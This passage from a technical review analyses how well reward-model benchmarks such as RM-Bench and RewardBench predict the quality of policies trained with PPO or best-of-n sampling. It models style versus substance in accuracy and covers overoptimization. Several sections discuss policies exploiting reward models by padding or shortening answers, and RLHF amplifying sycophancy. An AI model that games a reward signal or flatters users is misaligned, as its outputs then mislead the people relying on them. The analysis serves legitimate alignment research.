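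Ivison and colleagues also trained a fifth policy in the same way, using a reward model built on UltraFeedback, a collection of answers rated by GPT-4. Liu and colleagues ran this reward model through RM-Bench but left its policy out of the correlation without giving a reason. Adding the policy brings the total to fifteen points and gives r = 0.52, with a p-value of 0.048 if all fifteen are treated as independent. The published pattern still holds with this policy included, which is the best evidence that it isn't peculiar to the original four.

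The fifth reward model has the lowest overall RM-Bench score of the 36 in the full results (47.8%), yet its policy had the best average of the five across all eleven tests that Ivison and colleagues ran (62.2, against 58.7 for the next best). Much of its lead came from truthfulness and instruction following, which the RM-Bench correlation doesn't cover. Across the five reward models, the overall RM-Bench score correlates with this average at −0.57. With five points, that is also not significant (p = 0.31), but a developer who wanted a good general-purpose policy and trusted the overall score would have rejected the best of the five reward models.

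In a separate experiment, Ivison and colleagues compared four reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, trained either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of datasets. This time they trained all four policies on the same UltraFeedback prompts. The policies' averages fell between 61.6 and 62.8. These averages have a correlation of −0.37 with hard accuracy on RM-Bench, 0.02 with the overall RM-Bench score and −0.35 with RewardBench. By the four-point rule, the smallest of the three p-values is 0.63. The tighter control removed a confounder, but it also left little difference between the policies for a benchmark to predict.

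## Whether hard accuracy measures substance

Hard accuracy adds information that normal accuracy lacks. Across the 36 reward models in the full results of Liu and colleagues, the correlation between the two is only 0.28, so they rank the models quite differently. But a reward model that is better at spotting errors should do better on both easy and hard pairs, and across the same 36 models hard accuracy has a correlation of −0.59 with easy accuracy. Much of the added information is therefore about which style a reward model favors, and a bias toward plain answers raises hard accuracy just as ignoring style does.

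### The short-answer loophole

*Patterning in Practice* (2026), a study of how to remove biases from reward models, gives the usual interpretation of RM-Bench, which is that a reward model with high easy accuracy and low hard accuracy relies on style.

A reward model that ignores content and always prefers the shorter, plainer answer would score close to 100% on hard pairs, close to 0% on easy pairs and about 50% on normal ones. Its overall score would be 50%, the same as guessing or the style-driven model described earlier, which always prefers the longer answer, but a developer who ranked reward models by hard accuracy would put it first.

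One way of scoring answers may come close to this. A model trained with DPO can double as a reward model, and its score for an answer is the logarithm of how much likelier the answer is under that model than under a reference model. When they have no reference model, Liu and colleagues use the trained model's own probability alone. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so it shrinks with every extra token, and a short wrong answer will usually score higher than a long right one. Liu and colleagues scored four Tulu 2.5 models both ways, and the average accuracies were 57.5% to 62.1% with the reference model and 44.6% to 54.4% without it. Always preferring the shorter answer would produce averages near 50%, but so would guessing, and the published easy and hard accuracies cover only the version with the reference model.

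The three models with the highest published hard accuracies are milder cases: a Tulu 2.5 model trained with DPO on HH-RLHF (69.6%), SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (69.4%) and RewardModel-Mistral-7B-for-DPA-v1 (59.2%). All three are less accurate on easy pairs than on hard ones, so they seem to favour plain answers.

### Splitting accuracy into substance and style

SOLAR beats Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B by 23 points on hard pairs but loses to it by 7 points on normal pairs, where style gives no help either way. A small model can separate the two influences. It is only an illustration, since it boils thousands of comparisons down to two numbers. Suppose that substance adds an amount $s$ to the log-odds of picking the right answer, and that a richer style adds an amount $t$ to the log-odds of picking whichever answer has it. The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance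 of being wrong. Then

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{easy}}}{1-p_{\text{easy}}} = s + t, \qquad \ln\frac{p_{\text{hard}}}{1-p_{\text{hard}}} = s - t$$

so $s$ is half the sum of the two log-odds and $t$ is half their difference (easy minus hard). A positive $t$ means a preference for long, formatted answers and a negative $t$ means a preference for plain ones.

SOLAR's easy accuracy of 57.5% has log-odds of 0.30, and its hard accuracy of 69.4% has log-odds of 0.82. Half the sum, the substance term $s$, is 0.56, and half the difference, the style term, is −0.26. Skywork's log-odds are 2.09 and −0.14, so its substance term is 0.98 and its style term is 1.11. By this estimate, Skywork judges substance considerably better, while SOLAR is much less swayed by style and leans toward plain responses. The table adds three more models. Its last column is a check, because the style term drops out on normal pairs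 and $s$ alone should give the accuracy.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Substance (s) | Style (t) | Normal accuracy implied by s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 72.7 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 70.0 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 0.56 | −0.26 | 63.7 |
| Tulu 2.5, DPO on HH-RLHF | 53.6 | 63.0 | 69.6 | 0.49 | −0.34 | 61.9 |
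| Tulu 2.5, Chatbot Arena 2023 | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 52.6 |

The implied accuracies are 1 to 4 points too low, as one would expect if the effect of style varied from pair to pair, but they rank the five models correctly. Hard accuracy ranks them badly, since the two models with the highest hard accuracy come third and fourth on normal pairs.

Overall figures also hide differences between domains. In chat, SOLAR is the better judge of the two even on normal pairs (82.7% against 80.0%), so its hard accuracy of 80.3% there mostly reflects real skill. Maths is another matter:

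| Reward model, maths only | Easy | Normal | Hard | Substance (s) | Style (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 64.9 | 68.2 | 67.4 | 0.67 | −0.06 |
| Tulu 2.5, Nectar | 32.1 | 47.8 | 63.6 | −0.09 | −0.65 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 44.5 | 52.3 | 60.0 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 | 0.51 | 1.44 |

The first three models have hard accuracies within 8 points of one another. InternLM2-20B-Reward picks the correct solution about two times in three regardless of style, which is the ability the hard pairs are supposed to measure. The other two are close to chance when the styles match, and their hard accuracy comes from scoring shorter solutions higher.

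The Nectar reward model matters most here because the maths gain of the policy trained with it is one of the two points that dominate RM-Bench's correlation of 0.55 with policy results. Yet it can't tell correct gpt-4o solutions from incorrect ones. Hard accuracy predicted the gain, but apparently not by measuring the reward model's mathematical judgement. Perhaps a reward model that doesn't encourage padding does less damage to a policy's reasoning. Perhaps the Nectar model can detect the cruder mistakes of a 13-billion-parameter policy. Or the prompts may have helped, since they also differed between policies.

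### Richer style can also mean more content

The style term also partly reflects content. Liu and colleagues meant the plain-text and Markdown versions to differ only in formatting, but their published examples show that the content changed too. In the Schrödinger's cat example, the correct Markdown answer describes the box, the radioactive atom, the Geiger counter, the hammer and the poison, while the correct plain-text answer mentions none of the apparatus. A reward model that prefers the Markdown answer may be rewarding a fuller explanation, which many readers would also want.

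The rounding example has the opposite problem. The concise wrong answer just calls Python's rounding function, while the longer wrong answers also include the false claim that this function rounds halves away from zero. The hard pair therefore contains more evidence of error than the normal pair of concise answers, and a reward model that has learned how Python rounds could do better on the hard pair for that reason alone.

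Neither example shows how common the problem is, but together they mean that the gap between easy and hard accuracy mixes a preference for formatting with a preference for information. A reward model with no gap therefore isn't necessarily ideal.

### A less stylised policy and a better policy

The same split changes how to read the style-control experiment. Liu and colleagues compared a reward model's hard accuracy in chat with how little its policy loses once the judge's verdict is adjusted for length and Markdown. The HH-RLHF reward model accounts for most of the spread in that experiment. It is 33 points more accurate than the StackExchange model on hard pairs in chat, but less accurate on normal pairs (59.7% against 67.2%). In the two-term model, its substance term is slightly lower (0.28 against 0.36) and its style term is far lower (0.17 against 1.74).

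So one would expect the HH-RLHF policy to write more plainly and hence lose less under style control. These numbers give no reason to expect better answers from it. A reward model with a strong preference for short answers would do even better on both axes of the plot, because it would have very high hard accuracy and would train a policy with no padding for the adjustment to discount. It could do this even if it judged correctness no better than chance. Hard accuracy in chat may still be useful to a developer whose users complain about long answers.

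Rewards that favour brevity occur in practice. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained policies with a reward that favoured short answers before any correction, and tried four strengths of correction, from none to full. During training, the policy's answers became 35% shorter with no correction and 34% longer with full correction, while the two intermediate settings gave a 4% cut and a 13% increase. So removing the preference for short answers exposed the policy to a preference for long ones. Accuracy on held-out questions rose and then fell in all four runs. The run with full correction led for most of the time, but *Unlocking the Critic* doesn't attribute its lead to the change in length, and treats both the shortening and the lengthening as the policy exploiting the reward.

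### How far the benchmarks agree

Malik and colleagues found that RM-Bench scores correlate strongly with scores on other benchmarks, which suggests that RM-Bench measures little that the others miss. Across the 17 reward models in their PPO experiment, the RM-Bench score has a correlation of 0.98 with RewardBench, 0.96 with RewardBench 2, 0.98 with the correctness half of PPE, and 0.94 with the human-preference half of PPE.

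The three reward models with flipped labels inflate these correlations, as they did those with PPO results, because they fail every benchmark. The worst of them scores 33.1% on RM-Bench and 21.9% on RewardBench, where the other 14 models average 67.9% and 82.9%. It alone contributes 69% of the sum of products in the correlation with RewardBench, and the three together contribute 84%. Without these three models, the correlation with RewardBench falls from 0.98 to 0.69, and the correlation with RewardBench 2 from 0.96 to 0.78.

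The benchmarks would agree to some extent even if their aims were very different, because, as Malik and colleagues point out, RM-Bench builds on RewardBench and uses the same pool of prompts.

The two-term model also explains why reward models with similar overall RM-Bench scores can differ so much in hard accuracy. Because $t$ enters the easy and hard log-odds with opposite signs, most of it cancels in the average. The correlations of 0.69 and 0.78 therefore show that the benchmarks agree moderately well about substance among ordinary reward models, but they don't show whether hard accuracy agrees with RewardBench.

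The benchmarks' results differ most for the two reward models trained only on the Skywork collection. On RewardBench they score 88.3% and 87.1%, above all nine of the same-lineage models with ordinary training pairs, the best of which scores 85.9%. On RM-Bench they are among the lower scorers, at 67.3% and 66.1%. The policies trained against them with PPO scored below those of all nine. Two reward models are limited evidence, but in this case RewardBench would have misled a developer more than RM-Bench.

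There is more direct evidence that ordinary accuracy can depend a good deal on style. In RewardBench's maths pairs, the right solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found that swapping the two formats without changing the mathematics could reduce reward models' accuracy from above 95% to 73%. A benchmark that deliberately varies format, as RM-Bench does, avoids giving credit for relying on it.

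### Changing the reward model and training a policy with it

No published study seems to correlate hard accuracy on its own with the quality of policies trained with PPO. The closest available figure is the 0.45 calculated above from Liu and colleagues' four reward models.

Some researchers train a version of an ordinary reward model that is less sensitive to surface features, then test which of the two yields better answers. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a correlation, provided that the change affects only that sensitivity.

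Wu and colleagues added a penalty to reward model training that keeps the scores of an answer and its paraphrase close together. They used this robust reward model and a baseline of the same kind with standard training to align a language model. The outputs obtained with the robust version won up to 59% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. That was the best of several results, so the typical advantage was smaller. However, the robust version was less accurate on the unaltered RewardBench pairs in every section that they report, by between 1.7 points (reasoning) and 5.7 points (safety). A developer who chose by ordinary accuracy would have picked the reward model that led to worse outputs.

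This is the best evidence that robustness adds something to ordinary accuracy. It is less direct evidence for hard accuracy, because it concerns robustness to changes such as rewording, typos and stray quotation marks. A reward model could be robust to all of these and still score long answers above short ones.

In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the Skywork pairs with an extra loss term that penalizes information about which answer is longer in the model's internal representation of each pair. They then ran PPO on two 8-billion-parameter policies, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a Llama 3 model trained only on example answers. They compared the resulting policies with policies trained using an ordinary Skywork reward model or one of several existing length corrections, including a penalty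 of 0.001 reward points per token during PPO.

| Reward used in PPO | Llama 3.1 policy, average of nine tests | GSM8K (maths) | MMLU (knowledge) | HumanEval (code) | Llama 3 policy, average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Skywork reward model | 63.3 | 84.6 | 72.3 | 68.3 | 56.9 |
| Length penalty | 61.4 | 76.0 | 65.1 | 60.4 | 56.5 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 66.2 | 84.8 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 59.3 |

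Li and colleagues' method beats the ordinary reward model by 2.9 points with one policy and 2.3 with the other. These gains are probably more than noise, since runs with the same listed settings differed by 0.8 and 1.3 points in Malik and colleagues' experiment, though on a different set of tests. Most of the gain for the Llama 3.1 policy comes from three of the nine tests: IFEval (following precise instructions), RACE (reading comprehension) and TriviaQA (trivia questions). Its maths and general knowledge scores hardly changed. The IFEval gain is the most convincing because it appears with both policies (7.9 and 7.2 points). Some IFEval instructions limit length, and a policy that pads its answers less should follow those more easily.

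With the Llama 3.1 policy, RACE scores range from 53.9 to 78.9 depending on the reward. The length penalty scored highest, although it did worst on average. Such large differences suggest that scores on some of these tests depend on the form of an answer as well as its content.

The method also did better on chat. On Arena-Hard, with another language model as judge, the policy trained from Llama 3.1 won 54.3% of its comparisons with the baseline, and its answers averaged 679 tokens against the baseline's 754. Language-model judges tend to favour longer answers, so style is less likely to explain a win with shorter ones.

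It is still uncertain whether reduced length bias caused the gains. On RM-Bench, the correlation between a standard reward model's score and answer length was 0.53, and Li and colleagues' method reduced it only to 0.47, a small change compared with an improvement of 2 to 3 points across nine tests. The extra loss term might also have made the reward model a better judge of content. If so, normal accuracy would also have risen and could have predicted the gain.

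The length penalty gives a cleaner test of the loophole. It only shifts scores towards shorter answers, without helping the reward model recognize right ones. This lowers $t$ and leaves $s$ about the same, so it should raise hard accuracy and lower easy accuracy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing corrections for length bias consistently had this effect on RM-Bench. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the policies trained with the penalty were worse on average than those trained with the ordinary reward model, by 1.9 points for Llama 3.1 and 0.4 for Llama 3. The Llama 3.1 policy lost 7 to 9 points in maths, knowledge and code. A smaller penalty might have done less damage, but this is the result one would expect if raising hard accuracy by favouring short answers did not improve the policy.

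Li and colleagues' experiments with DPO also show that shortening answers doesn't necessarily improve them. With the Llama 3 policy, ordinary DPO gave answers of 437 tokens on Arena-Hard and an average of 53.3 on the nine tests. A length-controlled version of DPO cut the answers to 407 tokens but left the average at 53.3. DPO with Li and colleagues' own term added cut the answers to 405 tokens and raised the average to 60.1.

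## Why best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning give different answers

A reward model can pick good answers and still train a poor policy. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, reward models from a different lineage than the policy did well in best-of-n sampling but lagged in PPO. The two methods use different information from the scores and move the policy different distances from where it started.

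### The order of the scores and the gaps between them

Best-of-n sampling depends only on how the reward model orders the answers. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the chance that it delivers a particular answer $y$ as

$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^{-}(y)^n$$

where $F(y)$ is the chance that one draw from the starting policy scores no higher than $y$, and $F^{-}(y)$ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The powers appear because the best of n draws scores no higher than $y$ only if all n do. Any change to the scores that keeps their order leaves the result untouched. For the same reason, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best one for best-of-n sampling, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves.

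PPO also uses the size of the gaps. Suppose a policy has two equally likely answers to a prompt, and two reward models both score the better answer higher, one by 1 point and the other by 0.05. Both models have perfect accuracy. Best-of-16 delivers the worse answer only if all 16 draws produce it, which happens once in 65,536 attempts with either model. Under the optimal penalized policy, the chance of the better answer is

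$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\beta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap and $\beta$ the drift penalty. With β = 0.05, a gap of 1 all but eliminates the worse answer (about one chance in 485 million). A gap of 0.05 gives the better answer only 73% of the time.

Developers often normalize rewards, for example by dividing each reward model's scores by their standard deviation. Here, normalization would make the two gaps equal, and the two policies would be the same. Reward scale matters less without a drift penalty. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained most of their policies without this penalty and expected rescaling to have little effect on PPO, because their optimizer adjusts for the scale of the loss.

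Normalization can't fix an uneven spread of scores, though. If the policy sometimes writes gibberish, a reward model's scores may vary mostly between gibberish and sensible answers. Dividing by the standard deviation then leaves only a tiny gap between two sensible answers, which gives PPO little signal for preferring the better one, although best-of-n would still pick it.

### Distance from the starting policy

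Best-of-n sampling can't make any answer more than n times as likely, because the chance that an answer appears at all in n draws is at most n times its chance in one draw. The drift from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence, is also limited:

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16 the limit is about 1.8 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Researchers commonly treated this formula as exact until Beirami and colleagues showed that it is an upper bound. With two equally likely answers, the drift never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is.

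Penalized reinforcement learning has no comparable limit. The starting policy might write a particular bad answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model might mistakenly score it 1 point above all the others, which score the same. Best-of-16 would then return the bad answer at most 16 times in a million, while the optimal penalized policy with β = 0.05 would write it 99.8% of the time.

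Actual training would probably never find that answer, because the policy must write an answer before the reward model can score it. Shang and colleagues prove a stronger result for a simplified policy. Even when each update accounts for every possible answer, the reward model's errors barely change the policy within a given training time if they affect only answers that are unlikely enough at the start of training.

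The more serious errors are those a policy can reach in small steps, and length is a likely example. Any policy writes some answers slightly longer than usual. If these score higher, training makes them more common, and the next round of sampling yields some that are longer still. After many rounds, the policy could be writing answers longer than any in the reward model's training pairs or in a benchmark, at lengths where nobody has measured the reward model's accuracy.

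Gao and colleagues measured what happens as optimization continues. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimized a policy against the smaller ones. The true score rose at first and later fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the true score as

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

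with $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method. The first term is the early gain and the second is the growing cost of the reward model's errors.

PPO needed far more drift than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the policy and to damage it, so equal drift doesn't mean equal optimization across methods. When Gao and colleagues compared the two at the same reward-model score, the results looked much more alike, and PPO eventually reached a higher true score. This counts against the idea that PPO is inherently worse at handling a flawed reward model. Best-of-n can also overoptimize if n is large enough, and they tested n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats of drift. At n = 16 it stops early by design, whereas PPO continues until the developer stops it. In their experiments, the drift penalty acted much like stopping PPO early.

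### How well accuracy predicts each result

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used a synthetic setting to test whether reward model accuracy predicts the outcome of best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. They trained ten reward models on the same preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn was treated as the true human preference, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, giving 90 combinations. The policy and all ten reward models started from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

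Policy regret is the quality lost by optimizing for the substitute instead of the true preference. Wen and colleagues estimated it with the ratio

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

where $J$ is the average true score, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimized with the substitute and $\pi^*$ the one optimized with the true preference. A ratio of 1 means that nothing was lost, so higher is better.

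Accuracy on RewardBench's pairs had a Pearson correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO. The Spearman correlations were 0.75 and 0.61. Wen and colleagues call the link weak because reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies. They say accuracy predicts best-of-n results better because best-of-n stays closer to the starting policy, although at the n of 1,280 they used, it can drift by up to about 6 nats of KL divergence.

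The difference between the methods is less certain than it looks from these figures. The 90 combinations reuse ten reward models, so they are far from 90 independent observations. In an appendix that uses the same reward models, Wen and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.48 for PPO without a drift penalty, instead of 0.61. That discrepancy is nearly as large as the gap between PPO and best-of-n. In the same appendix, a penalty of 0.05 raised the correlation to 0.67, which fits the idea that a policy kept close to its starting point is easier to predict. With their six reward models, Ma and colleagues found a slightly higher correlation for PPO than for best-of-n.

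Wen and colleagues also found that the most predictive test pairs differ between the two methods. For best-of-n sampling, accuracy predicted best on pairs with a middling chosen answer and a poor rejected one. For PPO, it predicted best on pairs with a chosen answer among the strongest and a middling rejected one. They suggest that PPO takes the policy further into the high-quality range, so the reward model's accuracy there matters more. The PPO result favours benchmarks with subtle errors, such as RM-Bench, over those that pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's. The experiment did not vary style, so it doesn't bear on style control.

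Mismatched prompts make accuracy a worse predictor of PPO results in particular. When Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o reword a growing share of the benchmark's prompts, the correlation with accuracy fell steadily for PPO but was less affected for best-of-n. Measuring accuracy on the same subject as the test prompts improved the prediction only for best-of-n. Accuracy on maths pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on maths prompts, against 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy in other subjects. For PPO results on maths prompts, maths accuracy had the lowest correlation of the five subjects, at 0.15. Wen and colleagues suspect that prompts of different kinds influence one another during PPO, since every update changes the same weights.

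Going from two answers per prompt to five slightly raised the Spearman correlation, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains were smaller than the variation between repeated draws of the test set (0.04 to 0.05). With the number of human comparisons held fixed, extra answers still improved predictions for best-of-n but gave no significant advantage for PPO.

Why can two equally accurate reward models lead to such different policies? Wen and colleagues start from a model in which the score equals true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. They solve it numerically, but it has an exact solution. If accuracy is $a$, the share of any gain in reward-model score that is real is

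$$\cos^2(\pi a)$$

At 75% accuracy, half of the gain in reward-model score is a gain in true quality, and at 90% about nine-tenths is. In this model, accuracy alone determines that fraction, and true quality never falls as the reward-model score rises.

Wen and colleagues found that, among reward models of similar accuracy, the true score held up under heavier optimization for some and fell for others. Normally distributed noise can't produce a fall, so either the noise has a distribution with more extreme errors, or some of the errors are systematic. A bias towards long answers would be systematic, since it raises the scores of long answers on every prompt.

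### Score variance and the speed of learning

Reward models also differ in how quickly they teach. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* analyses reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the current policy's answers to a prompt. If the answers the policy is likely to write all score about the same, the policy gets little signal about which to favour. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average score by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

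$$\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$$

so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time 10 times longer. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score. A second theorem, for a simplified policy, shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while an almost entirely inaccurate one is fast, if the inaccurate one happens to score one good answer far above the rest. A third shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy.

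The main experiment used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the measure of true preference. It trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO against five ordinary reward models and a sixth made by compressing ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order. The sixth had perfect accuracy, but its scores had a variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others, even though all the scores had been put on the same scale. The policy improved much more slowly with the sixth model than with the less accurate ones.

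Across six reward models, the gain in true score after one pass through the training prompts had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on answers from other models. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy. The artificial sixth model is probably much of the reason the correlations with accuracy are negative. The five ordinary models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own answers, so comparing them can't show which of the two mattered.

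High variance doesn't guarantee quality either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score (65.4) had the highest variance for every starting policy. It produced the largest gains in its own score, but not in true quality. A reward model that strongly favors longer answers would also have high variance if the policy's answers vary in length, and the policy would quickly learn to write longer ones.

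Early in training, the most useful reward model can be one that makes mistakes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found that an imperfect reward model improved the policy faster than ArmoRM itself did for the first couple of passes, though the gains levelled off sooner. Similarly, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones, as judged by separate reward models.

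Shang and colleagues explain how an error can help. In their simplified policy, the force that raises an answer's probability is

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

where $V$ is the policy's current average score. Suppose the best answer scores 1 and has a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre one scores 0.8 and has a probability of 30%, and many bad answers share the rest and score −1. The average is −0.44, so the force on the mediocre answer is about 26 times that on the best one. The policy converges on the mediocre answer, and the best answer becomes rarer at first. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would remove this obstacle. Best-of-16 wouldn't face it at all, because it delivers the best answer whenever that answer turns up in 16 draws, about 15% of the time.

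The mediocre answer in this example could be a long, fluent one with a single mistake. If the reward model scores it just below the short, correct answer, RM-Bench counts the pair as a success, but the policy may still converge to the flawed answer because it writes such answers more often. Hard accuracy misses this because it depends on which answer scores higher, not on how often the policy writes each one.

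Shang and colleagues built a version of accuracy that partly accounts for the policy. It doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when every rejected answer scores below the policy's average, since such answers are unlikely to become more common. This version usually predicted the policies' gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were still weak. Weighting each pair of answers by how likely the policy was to write them didn't consistently help.

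### Unequal reward models and similar policies

Ivison and colleagues ran both methods with their four reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters. In best-of-n sampling, each reward model chose among the same 16 answers from the starting policy. The PPO runs for all four used prompts from UltraFeedback.

| Reward model (size, training pairs) | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | PPO average | PPO result on GSM8K |
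|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13 billion, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70 billion, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70 billion, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

The best-of-16 averages span 4.2 points, while the PPO averages span 1.2. The averages themselves can't be compared between the two methods, because the best-of-16 average covers only the tests with long answers. The first reward model is the weakest on RewardBench and in best-of-16, but the policy trained with it ranks second.

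The choice of reward model mattered more in maths than the averages suggest. The 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback model raised the policy's GSM8K score from 46% to 58%, 5 points more than any other reward model did. Elsewhere, the better reward models made little difference. Both UltraFeedback models also trained better policies than either mixture model did. Matching prompts could explain this, but the order stayed the same when Ivison and colleagues added maths and code prompts to the training set, so the quality of the preference pairs may matter more.

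The choice of training prompts still affected how well a reward model worked. When the policy trained on GSM8K's own training questions, the 70-billion-parameter reward models brought large gains, up to 62%. The smaller UltraFeedback model did worse with any maths prompts than with the UltraFeedback prompts it had learned from. A benchmark score doesn't reflect this effect, because each reward model gets one score whichever prompts the developer later trains on.

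### Where a style bias should do harm

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how both methods spread an unwanted trait, in its case a chatbot's habit of agreeing with the user. If the trait is more common among the starting policy's high-scoring answers than among its answers in general, stronger optimization makes it more common, whether that means a larger n or a weaker drift penalty. Under weak optimization the increase is roughly

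$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,g}{\beta}$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that already have the trait and $g$ is the average score advantage of having it. (The paper defines β the other way up.) The same reasoning applies to padding. A policy that pads half its answers has more room to change than one that already pads 95% of them.

An invented example shows how the size of the effect depends on distance. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct and, independently, half are padded. The reward model adds 0.3 points for correctness and 0.1 for padding, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. On RM-Bench-style pairs, its accuracy would be about 61% when only the correct answer is padded and 56% when only the wrong one is, so the bias lowers accuracy by only 5 percentage points.

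| Method | Drift (nats) | Correct answers (%) | Padded answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.8 | 63 | 54 |
| Optimal penalized policy, same drift | 1.8 | 64 | 55 |
| Optimal penalized policy, more drift | 20 | 87 | 65 |
| Optimal penalized policy, β = 0.05 | 201 | 99.8 | 88 |

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning amplify the bias almost equally at the same drift. The padding it adds grows with drift, from 4 points in best-of-16 to 15 points at 20 nats of drift and 38 points in the last row, an extreme that real training wouldn't reach.

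The share of correct answers also rises in every row. In this example, a style bias makes the policy wordier without making it less accurate. The bias would lower test scores if the tests penalized length, or if the reward model kept rewarding length but stopped recognizing correct answers once they became unusually long. The example excludes the second possibility by assuming that the 0.3 and 0.1 never change.

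Some evidence from longer training fits this account. Ivison and colleagues found that continued PPO training kept improving results on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, while results on IFEval and GSM8K declined. A growing preference for style would produce this pattern, because such judges tend to favour longer answers, but so would other kinds of overoptimization, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Li and colleagues obtained large IFEval gains with a reward model less sensitive to length, which also fits this account.

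*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that DPO and similar methods also overoptimize, and that their policies rely more on length when they are small or when training keeps them close to the starting model. If PPO behaves the same way, much of the padding may appear early in training. Correcting for length during training did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length can't be its only source.

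None of these experiments relates hard accuracy to the policy's quality at successive stages of PPO training. If small style biases harm the policy gradually, the advantage of a style-controlled benchmark should grow as training continues. The PPO table by Malik and colleagues can't show whether this happens, because it gives only the best checkpoint for each reward model.
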